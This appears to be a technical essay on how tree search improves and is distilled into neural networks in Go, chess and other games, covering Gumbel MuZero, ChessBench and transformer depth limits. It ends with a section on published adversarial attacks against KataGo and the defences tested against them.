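| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The target is therefore an improvement. The network's own policy is one of the candidates in the maximization, and its penalty is zero. The optimum does at least as well after subtracting its penalty, so its average value can't be lower than the network's. This is the inequality in the theorem, with the search's estimates $q$ in place of the true values $Q^\pi$.

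The formula also implies that search adds nothing when all the moves have the same value. The solution is then $y=\pi$, so the target is just the network's existing policy. This is nearly the case in a badly lost position, where every move has a value near −1. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes AlphaZero-style Go programs as weak in handicap games, where they start far behind. KataGo, an open-source Go program, does better because it also optimizes its score, which lets it distinguish between losing moves.

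### When a little search makes the policy worse

Visit counts only approximate the optimum. Grill and colleagues show that if the optimum stays fixed during the search, each move's share of visits differs from its optimal share by at most $(k-1)/(k+N)$. This bound is about 0.01 for the two-move example after 96 simulations. For Go, with 362 possible moves, it is 0.18 after 1,600 simulations and 0.88 after 50, and the latter is too loose to be informative.

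Small simulation budgets cause several problems. When the search finds a strong continuation, it may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect it. Counts are whole numbers, so five simulations can express only coarse preferences. The search also provides no new information about moves it never tries. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit counts in a scaled-down MuZero with the exact solution $y$ and tested it on Ms. Pacman. With 5 simulations per move, the modified program learned faster and reached higher scores, mostly because it had a better training target. The two versions became comparable at about 24 simulations.

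*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022) gives an example where a small search is worse than none. Three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from the network scores 0.2 on average. A program that uses two simulations to try the two most likely moves, then plays the better one, always scores 0. Training on its choices would lower the good move's probability further, making the next search less likely to try it. Adding random noise, as AlphaGo Zero does, doesn't guarantee an improvement either, because the noise can make an already optimal policy worse.

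Their remedy, Gumbel MuZero, chooses which moves to search by controlled randomness. For each move it draws a random number $g(a)$ from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to $\log\pi(a)$. The move with the highest total is then an exact random sample from the network's policy, and the top $n$ moves are a sample of $n$ different moves. The program evaluates these and plays the one with the highest

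$$g(a)+\log\pi(a)+\sigma(q(a)),$$

where $\sigma$ is any increasing function. Let A be the move that led before the program added $\sigma(q)$, and B the move it finally plays. B started no higher than A, so it can only have overtaken A by having a value at least as high. This is true for every draw of the random numbers. Since A by itself is a sample from the network's policy, the final choice is at least as good on average as that policy. In the three-move example, two simulations include the good move 49% of the time, so a program that gives $q$ enough weight scores about 0.49.

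With a larger budget, Gumbel MuZero spreads its simulations evenly over the sampled moves, discards the worse half, and repeats. It also changes the training target by giving unvisited moves the policy's average value, so the network doesn't learn to avoid moves merely because the search didn't try them. If the search in the example tried only the two bad moves, their probabilities would fall and the good move's would rise.

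On 9×9 Go, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move during training, whereas Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. On the full board with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded ordinary MuZero. The repair therefore matters most when there are few simulations compared with the number of moves. The proof still assumes that the search evaluates moves correctly.

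Later work has changed both the targets and the searches that produce them. Frankston and Howard use Grill's exact solution at every position in the tree, working back from the leaves. In one of their examples, going left is worth 1, while going right leads to a choice between −3 and 2. With a random choice there, right is worth −0.5, so left looks better. If the later choice is improved first, the value of right rises to 1.98. In Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, networks trained this way matched the quality of conventionally trained ones in about a third of the time. The gain comes from the speed of evaluating positions in large batches. The tree is less well directed, because it follows the network's priors instead of adapting to results.

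The parallel search that Oren and colleagues study has a different defect. All its sampled lines of play eventually descend from the same opening move, so the target puts all its probability on that move. They fix this by keeping value estimates for the other moves, an idea similar to one that de Vries and others proposed in 2025. The resulting search improved policies more than Gumbel search did in an equal comparison. Deep search isn't always necessary. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's Atari results without it by combining a penalized policy update with training the network to predict the results of its actions.

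### What the training target leaves out

After 1,600 simulations of a Go position, the search tree can hold well over a thousand positions, including the replies that refute the rejected moves. But the network learns only from the 362 move probabilities at the root and the result of the game. Two searches that reject a move for quite different reasons can therefore produce the same target. The policy loss doesn't reward the network for representing a refutation, so a heuristic that predicts the right probabilities does just as well as internal look-ahead. A program could also train on the visit counts of deeper positions, but these are the least reliable because most of those positions have had only a few simulations.

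The second gap is that the theorem needs an improvement in every state, but training works only on the states that come up in self-play, and the network has to generalize to the rest. More search may not help there, because the search gets its values from the same network. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluating the same position again repeats the same error, and that a better result by the search's own estimates does not guarantee better play. If the network misjudges many similar positions in the same direction, as strong Go programs do with large circular groups of stones, averaging over them does not remove the error.

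### Ladders and the fixed number of steps

The fixed number of layers in a forward pass matters most when a position calls for a long calculation, as a ladder does in Go. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. Here White is to move, and the white group on the left has one liberty, marked with an asterisk:

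```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  W  .
.  .  .  B  .  .  .  .
.  .  B  W  *  .  .  .
.  B  W  W  B  .  .  .
.  B  W  B  .  .  .  .
.  .  B  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

If White plays there, the group has two liberties. Black fills one, White extends again, and the stones zigzag towards the top right until the group connects to the lone white stone and escapes. Without that stone, the group runs into the edge, and Black captures it on the twelfth move. On a full 19×19 board, capturing the same shape in the same corner would take 56 moves. The stones around the group are identical with or without the lone stone, so local patterns can't show whether the group will escape, which may be why AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late.

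A search adds at most one position per simulation, so it needs at least 56 simulations to follow the long ladder to its end. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network has 39 convolutional layers before its output layers, too few to play out the ladder at one move per layer. But each layer combines information from neighbouring points, including diagonal ones, so information can cross the board in 18 layers. Instead of playing the ladder out, a network could learn to check its path for a white stone, which gives the right answer in simple cases like this one.

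Complexity theorists study such limits using *circuits*, networks of logic gates whose depth is the longest path from input to output. The class $TC^0$ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve if their size grows polynomially with the input size and their gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. $NC^1$ allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input size but limits each gate to a few inputs. Every problem in $TC^0$ is also in $NC^1$.

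William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one forward pass of a *transformer*, the architecture behind language models and Leela's chess network, can compute only functions in $TC^0$. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states the result for transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows logarithmically with the input length.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) calls it widely believed that $NC^1$ contains problems outside $TC^0$, but this is a conjecture. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses it to derive a limit for a task that resembles the ladder problem. The input describes two separate chains of equal length, and the model must find the end of the chain that contains a given point. If the conjecture is true, no fixed-depth transformer can do this for chains of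 every length without writing out intermediate steps. A real ladder may be easier because its path across the board is so regular.

The conjecture may be resolved soon. AI systems settled several old problems in complexity theory in autumn 2026, but the results that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described on 25 November in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) do not include this one.

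Some limits on what transformers can compute have been proved without relying on unproven conjectures. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites Michael Hahn's 2020 proof that transformers with "hard" attention, a simplified version of the real mechanism, can't determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones. It also cites unconditional limits for more realistic multi-layer transformers. These limits depend on how much information the network can pass between positions.

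These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, so they don't determine what a particular network can do on a 19×19 board, where a large enough lookup table would solve every ladder. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this focus on growing inputs with a 152-layer image network, which still counts as constant-depth because its number of layers doesn't increase with the input.

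Following a long chain also doesn't always take a long calculation. Suppose we store, for each point on a chain, the point one step ahead. Looking up the entry for that next point gives the point two steps ahead, and repeating the process gives the points four steps ahead, then eight, and so on. Six rounds of doubling cover 64 steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls a problem inherently serial only if no such shortcut keeps the required depth small as the problem grows. Finding the end of a chain is therefore not inherently serial, even though it probably needs more than constant depth. Researchers also widely assume, but haven't proved, that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions are inherently serial.

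Extra steps outside the network remove the depth limit. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a constant-depth transformer can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates by writing out $T$ intermediate steps. A search program similarly gives a Go network extra steps by running it on one position after another. Distillation must fit as much of that calculation as it can into a single pass.

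Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) gives some evidence of how a trained network does this for ladders. Du examined Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, and found that a very small subset of the network's components is causally responsible for its judgement of ladders. This suggests that training produced a specialized mechanism for a common pattern, which fits a learned shortcut better than a general search inside the network. The study doesn't show whether those components trace the ladder's moves or just check for a stone in its path.

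## How much strength remains when search is switched off

Researchers can measure how much of a search a network reproduces in a single forward pass by turning the search off, playing the move the network rates as most probable, and seeing how much weaker the program becomes.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaGo Zero's raw network rated 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full program. Silver and colleagues also entered older versions of the program, including AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The Elo formula converts the rating gaps into expected scores for the raw network:

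| Opponent (all using search) | Rating | Raw network's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 37% |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 2% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1 in 32,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 1 in 211,000 |

So a single forward pass came close to a program that had beaten a professional using search on many machines. The last two rows shouldn't be taken literally. Playing 211,000 games to check the prediction is impractical, and if a player loses every game, the results don't show how far behind it is. A gap of 2,130 points therefore has to be estimated mostly from games against players of intermediate strength, and errors can accumulate across those comparisons. Elo also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Jones (2021) points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that this fails completely in games like rock-paper-scissors. Search clearly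 made the player much stronger in Go, but the exact number means little.

### ChessBench

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale. They tried to distill Stockfish 16, a chess engine that combines search with a small, fast evaluation network, into transformers that play without search. As in the Atari work of Guo and colleagues, the teacher never improves.

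The researchers took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and removed duplicate positions, which left about 530 million. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each position and another 50 on each legal move. That produced 15.3 billion move evaluations, about 8,864 days of work for one copy of the engine. Stockfish gives its scores $c$ in hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula converts them into a winning percentage:

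$$\text{win\%}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

A lead of one pawn becomes 59%, and a lead of nine pawns, roughly a queen, becomes 96%. The networks learned to predict which of 128 equal bins the percentage fell into. The researchers called the dataset ChessBench and compared three prediction targets:

- *Action values.* The network reads a position and a move, and predicts Stockfish's winning percentage after that move. To play, the program asks about every legal move and picks the best.
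- *State values.* The network reads only a position. The program tries each legal move and picks the one that leads to the worst position for the opponent.
- *Behavioural cloning.* The network predicts Stockfish's best move directly.

Choosing moves by state value or action value already involves looking one move ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes choosing by value as emulating a search of depth 1. With state values, the program applies the rules and gives the network the position that results from each move. With action values, the network has to infer each move's consequences, but an outside loop still compares about 30 alternatives. Of the three methods, only behavioural cloning produces a raw network in the strict sense.

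The main experiments used action values and transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament with 400 games for each pair of players, which included AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish:

| System | Favourite move, one pass | Best value among legal moves | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
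| Transformer trained on Stockfish (270 million) | – | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | – | – | 2,711 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | – | – | 2,935 |

When searching, AlphaZero and Leela used 400 simulations per move. AlphaZero's policy alone was 693 Elo points weaker than its full search, and looking one move ahead recovered 215 of those points. Leela's policy was 566 points weaker, and looking one move ahead recovered 126. The transformer finished 412 points below its teacher, which gives it an expected score of about 8.5% against it. The smaller transformers were rated 2,259 and 2,025.

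Memorization can't explain these results. The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move in the sequence was right. AlphaZero solved 95.6% with search.

The teacher was also weaker than it could have been. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, the two Stockfish settings use roughly the same total time. But the teacher had to spend 50 milliseconds on every move, however bad, while the other version could divide its time freely among the moves, which made it 224 Elo stronger.

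Calling a large network 30 times per move can use up much of the computation that removing search was supposed to save. The largest transformer took 57 milliseconds per move, 27 times less than its teacher. Leela's 400-simulation search took 116 milliseconds and was 559 Elo stronger than the transformer. Leela's policy alone took 4.3 milliseconds and was about as strong as the transformer. These times don't settle which approach is best, because the systems differ in their training and inputs, and Ruoss and colleagues weren't trying to build an efficient engine.

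### Why one network has two ratings

On Lichess, the largest transformer reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but 2,299 when it played mainly against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues give three possible reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the transformer more chances to make a mistake. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. The transformer also sometimes makes tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably than people do.

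The chess masters who reviewed the network's games found evidence for the third explanation. The network played aggressively, often giving up material to expose the opponent's king, and in most of its losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. Their review was qualitative and covered only selected games, and the study didn't measure how much each cause contributed.

In the network's training labels, every forced win that Stockfish found became 100%, whether checkmate was three moves away or five, so the network could switch from one winning plan to another without finishing any of them. To prevent this, the researchers added a rule. If the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the program played whichever of them Stockfish preferred. The player on Lichess therefore used a little search in positions it was already winning. A second rule dealt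 with draws by repetition, which the network couldn't foresee because its input left out the earlier positions.

The gap between the network's 2,299 and the teacher's 2,711 is the useful measure of distillation, because both ratings come from the same tournament. The 2,895 rating mainly shows how well the network plays against people, who may not punish its mistakes as often.

### What held the copy back

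Ruoss and colleagues looked for the bottleneck by training many versions of the 9-million-parameter network on data from a million games. In this table, the Elo ratings are relative to behavioural cloning:

| Target | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Behavioural cloning | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

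The action-value network was strongest when all the networks learned from the same games, because each position gave it about 30 labelled moves. With equal numbers of examples, its lead over the state-value network disappeared. Behavioural cloning stayed about 250 points behind, and Ruoss and colleagues suspect this is because its target records only the best move. Richer targets also did better in the Hex experiments, though by only 50 Elo. But the two value networks also compare all the legal moves during play, which added 126 points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero. Some of the 250-point gap may therefore come from this small search rather than from better learning.

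A better teacher didn't help at this size. Giving Stockfish ten times as long to compute each label changed puzzle accuracy from 84.0% to 83.3%. The variety of positions mattered far more. Sampling positions as often as they occur in real games, so that common openings dominated, lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 49.9%.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7% and 40.5% of the puzzles, and those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5%. The researchers note that extra layers could let a transformer carry out more steps of a search. The result is compatible with that, but extra layers can also help a network build better pattern detectors.

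Another test used Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces on the back rank. The smallest of the main transformers fell from 2,054 Elo to 1,539. The pieces move as usual, so the shuffle should affect a program that calculates from the rules less. The drop suggests that the network depends heavily on how closely a position resembles its training data. Ruoss and colleagues didn't report how much a program with search would lose in the same test, so it's hard to say how much of the 515-point drop is due to the missing search.

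### Leela's stronger networks

In the online discussion *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, one commenter doubted that DeepMind's network was the strongest without search, because Leela's developers had often claimed grandmaster strength for theirs. The developers then compared the networks on 1,000 difficult puzzles. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports that their newest network, BT4, solved more puzzles by choosing each move in a single pass than DeepMind's largest transformer did by comparing the values of moves.

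Monroe and Chalmers, who work on Leela's networks, found the same in games. They trained a network with 243 million parameters on 500 million self-play games from an earlier Leela run, in which the search examined 600 positions per move. The network was rated 2,347 when it chose moves in a single pass and 2,385 when it chose them by value, compared with 2,299 for DeepMind's transformer on the same scale. The single-pass player used about one thirty-third as much computation as DeepMind's transformer.

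Much of Leela's progress came from changing the architecture to suit chess. The older convolutional networks needed at least seven layers to connect opposite corners of the board, even though a bishop can cross it in one move. A transformer can connect any two squares in one layer. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the raw policy of BT4, a transformer, is 270 Elo stronger than that of the best convolutional network, with slightly fewer parameters and about 40% less computation. A raw network may therefore be weak because its architecture doesn't suit the game, so its weakness doesn't show that the search is impossible to compress.

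A stronger raw network doesn't necessarily close the gap between playing with and without search, because it also improves the search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) added their latest architecture to Leela, and the full engine gained over 100 Elo and won tournaments against Stockfish. They note that major engine releases rarely gain more than 50 Elo.

In some positions, the network without search is even more accurate than a huge search. In one game against Stockfish, Leela reached a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its position as easily winning. Monroe and Chalmers later ran their network on the position, and it gave a 76% chance of a draw and put 93% of its probability on the only move that holds. The game was drawn. Stockfish used a different evaluation network, so the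 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, but it does show that a single pass through a network can get right what a deep search with a worse evaluation gets wrong.

### Does search matter more in training or in play?

Switching off search after training leaves a network that search has already shaped. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of search during training from its effect afterward in MuZero, which searches with a learned model. They trained versions on eight tasks, using full search for some purposes but not others. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the level of an untrained network and 100 is the level of full MuZero.

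| Where the program used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step look-ahead for training targets) | 46.7 |
| Only for choosing moves in training | 66.7 |
| Only for computing training targets | 68.5 |
| For both, but not in final play | 90.3 |
| For both, and in final play | 100 |

Search was therefore most useful as a teacher, both because it provided better targets and because it led the program to more useful situations. But the median hides large differences between tasks:

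| Task | With search in play | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go, games won against Pachi | 72% | 40% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles), solved | 97% | 85% |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum), score | 620 | 203 |
| Ms. Pacman, score | 45,347 | 41,960 |
| Hero (an Atari game), score | 29,917 | 29,970 |

In Go, switching off search lowers playing strength by about 234 Elo. AlphaGo Zero's drop was much larger, at 2,130 Elo, but this experiment used a smaller board and only 150 simulations per move. In Hero, search gave no benefit by the end of training.

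Networks trained with a search limited to two steps performed reasonably well in Sokoban and Go, although deeper search still helped in both. More search during final play didn't reliably improve results. With 625 simulations, the median score across the tasks Hamrick and colleagues tested this way was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number, possibly because errors in the learned model built up.

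In Sokoban, when the program tried every available action and took the one with the highest value, it did much worse than when it followed its policy, even though it used the real game rules. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value estimates were poor for actions the policy rarely took. ChessBench avoids this problem by labelling every legal move, good or bad. The advantage of one-move look-ahead in chess therefore depends on accurate values for bad moves as well as good ones, which may not be available in other games.

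### Buying out the search with more training

Developers can compensate for less search by training for longer or using a larger network. Jones measured this trade-off in Hex by training about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, ten times as much training computation made up for about a fifteen-fold cut in computation during play. This held until the program examined only one position per move. At that rate, a 64-fold cut would require about 34 times as much training computation.

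Jones had expected computation to go further during play than in training, because a search has to solve only the current position, whereas training has to cover every position that might arise. But the benefit of training carries over to every later move. Suppose the original training used as much computation as a million moves played with search. Ten times the training uses the equivalent of nine million more, and each later move needs 14/15 less search computation, so the extra training saves computation overall after about 9.6 million moves. That makes it worthwhile for a program that thousands of people use, but a research team that only wants to win one match would do better to use more search.

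Nobody has established that the rate carries over to Go or chess. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) examined a related question in Connect Four and Pentago, and found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero fell well below the best possible curve predicted from those smaller games. If the same law holds in Go and chess, networks up to a hundred times bigger would have reached higher ratings in the same training time. According to the paper, one good reason to keep networks small is that slower networks get fewer simulations when there is a time limit.

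### A game that punishes every mistake

In *Searching for Primes*, Crasmaru (2026) built a token game that is much less forgiving than chess, where a player can often survive a slightly inferior move. Solving the game on an $N\times N$ board amounts to splitting a number of about $2N$ bits into its two prime factors, and there is no known fast way to do this on ordinary computers. Crasmaru trained a network to copy the moves of a solver that had been given the factors, then had the network play on new numbers without being given their factors.

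| Board size $N$ | Moves predicted correctly | Solved by the network alone | Solved with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97% | 70% | 5 of 5 |
| 12 | 93% | 8% | 4 of 5 |
| 16 | 95% | 5% | 2 of 5 |
| 64 | 93% | 0% | – |

At $N=16$ a solution takes about 60 moves. If each move has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting all of them right is $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%, which matches the network's score. This is the bad case in Ross and colleagues' analysis, where one error can ruin everything that follows. The accuracy figures also overstate the network's ability, because most moves follow a trivial rule and only a few depend on the factors.

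The search results come from only five numbers per size, with up to 20,000 simulations per move, but they are consistent with the same explanation. Search can recover from a wrong first choice by trying others, which is impossible for a network that commits to every move. When Crasmaru added the solver's target position to the input at $N=12$, the network solved every instance, so it could carry out a plan but couldn't identify the right one without the target. The solver's moves depended on information missing from the position, so imitating them on large boards would require the network to factor large numbers.

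### What a gap in strength can show

The difference in strength between a program with and without search measures how much that search still adds in the positions that come up in play, so it depends on the search as well as the network. The gap for the ChessBench transformer grows from 412 to 636 points if we compare the same network with the better-organized version of Stockfish instead of with its teacher. A small gap can also mean that the search was poor. For example, the Hex apprentice matched its teacher partly because the teacher judged positions by random play.

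As with the Hex apprentice, players with equal ratings can choose different moves. The largest ChessBench transformer and Leela's policy network were rated 2,299 and 2,292, a difference within the margin of error, but the transformer failed 4.6% of the puzzles and Leela's network failed 11.4%.

A network's rating is weak evidence of how it chooses its moves. One network might calculate every sequence up to three moves long and miss anything deeper, while another calculates nothing but recognizes nine out of ten winning patterns, however long they take to play out. The two could earn the same rating against ordinary opponents, and both would lose to an engine that runs hundreds of simulations. The size of the gap between a network's ratings with and without search therefore doesn't establish whether the network looks ahead internally.

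The way strength grows during training also doesn't show whether a network has learned patterns or learned to look ahead. Jones looked for sudden jumps that might mark the discovery of a key insight, and found smooth curves in Hex. Gradual improvement in either ability could produce such curves.

The ChessBench transformer may also have an exploitable weakness that its rating doesn't reflect. It plays almost deterministically after the opening, and Ruoss and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone who played it repeatedly would find one.

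## Adversarial games: where strong Go programs fail

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and it won almost every game. There had been some reason to expect otherwise, because idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

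KataGo's training resembles AlphaZero's, but its network also receives hand-designed inputs, including each group's liberties and whether a ladder works. Wang and colleagues estimate that the raw network plays like a weak professional and that KataGo is stronger than any human when it runs more than 128 simulations per move.

### Training an opponent for one program

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a second, much smaller network, the *adversary*, to beat it. The adversary started from random parameters and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. It used a tree search like AlphaZero's, except that on KataGo's turns the search sampled a move from KataGo's policy network. The attackers therefore needed to run KataGo's network, but they didn't need to see its parameters.

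An untrained adversary would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn little, so the researchers first trained it against an early version. They switched to later versions as the adversary's win rate rose, and then gave KataGo increasing amounts of search.

The first adversary exploited the end of the game. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the rules KataGo trained under give no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The raw network passed before removing such stones, while estimating its winning chance at above 99.5%. The adversary then passed too and won. It beat the raw network in 99.9% of games but couldn't beat KataGo with 32 or more simulations per move, presumably because a search that tries a pass soon reaches the end of the game, where the rules give the exact result.

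Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and repeated the training. The new adversary found a different weakness, which also worked against the ordinary version of KataGo:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw network) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 simulations per move, while KataGo needs more than an hour per move to run 10 million simulations on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

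The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. It ranked at about novice level on a public server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice, a cycle that Elo ratings can't represent.

### How KataGo misjudges a ring

The second adversary wins by capturing a large group of stones that forms a closed ring, so researchers call its strategy the *cyclic attack*. Here is a simplified example, in which the outer white stones are safe:

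```
.  W  W  W  W  W  .
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  B  W
W  B  W  W  *  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  B  W
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
.  W  W  W  W  W  .
```

The black ring and the eight white stones inside it share their only liberty, marked with an asterisk. If Black plays there, Black captures the eight stones and the ring is safe. If White plays there first, White captures all sixteen black stones. In real games the ring is larger and looser, and Black's last chance to save it usually comes several moves before the capture.

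In a typical game, the adversary starts with a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves in one analysed game. KataGo has simple ways to save the ring but plays elsewhere, and it usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. This estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

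David Wu, who created KataGo, gives a simplified explanation in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. A group is safe if it has two *eyes*, separate empty spaces that the opponent can't fill at the same time, and having many liberties also helps it survive. Wu believes the network learns something like a rule that starts anywhere in the group and follows its stones in every direction, adding up eyes and liberties until it runs out of stones. If the group forms a ring, the count never ends, and the same liberties are counted again on each lap. In the diagram, ten laps would turn one liberty into ten. Wu says such a rule works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. He adds that the group often survives even when the rule fails in principle, so training does little to push the network toward a harder rule.

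Wang and colleagues found that the closed shape itself matters. They made pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones broke the ring but left the best moves and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. A few channels in layer 26 also responded differently, and later training on ring positions changed the same channels. These channels show an effect of the mistake, but the researchers caution that its cause may lie in earlier layers. The analysis also doesn't confirm Wu's counting rule.

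People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving it nine stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have used cyclic attacks to beat several other top programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

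### Why more search helps only slowly

Averaging over more positions doesn't help if the network rates the ring as safe in all of them. The search has to follow the right line until the capture is close enough for the network's estimate to change.

Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations per move, each the last position from which it could still have won. With 500,000 simulations, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. Extra search therefore corrects some of these mistakes, in addition to making KataGo less likely to build rings.

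But the adversary can adapt. Those ten games came from an early version that had trained against KataGo using at most 256 simulations per move. The final version had trained against up to 131,072, and its attacks took longer to complete. When it beat KataGo at 10 million simulations, the last move that could have saved KataGo came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion simulations per move in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

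### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. After five months, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new KataGo network that used just 32 simulations per move. With further training, however, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended network:

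| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move by the defended program | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training computation, relative to the defended network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
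| | | 65,536 | 56% | |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% | |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the cost of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. This makes the transformer look expensive to attack, but most of the 467% is the cost of the original adversary. The additional training took 409 days on one V100 graphics processor, compared with 563 for the transformer itself. The attack on the May 2024 network needed only 293 additional days, less than 1% of what KataGo's training had taken by then. (Tseng and colleagues also estimate a higher training cost for the original KataGo, which lowers the first cyclic attack's share from 14% to 10%.)

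Training on attack positions worked well against attacks that KataGo's developers already knew about. When they added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 network to the training data, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 simulations fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's win rate at 512 simulations fell from 91% to zero. The next adversary got around this defence by building a larger ring.

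In the *gift attack*, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo offers the adversary two stones for no good reason. It then needs to capture one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, and a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. One of KataGo's inputs marks forbidden repetitions, so it had this information. The attack becomes much weaker once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 simulations. Pelrine, who got it to work only against the raw network, points out that the damage always follows within a few moves, whereas a cyclic attack can delay it almost indefinitely.

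In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues first trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, with 18% of its training games against that adversary and the rest self-play. They then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. After the last round of defence, KataGo reliably beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds when it used at least 16 simulations per move, but it lost to the one trained next. Every adversary used a ring, with changes in its size, its position or the stones inside it that hardly matter to a person. In every case KataGo could have captured the stones inside the ring first, and an amateur who took over at the right moment would do so almost every time.

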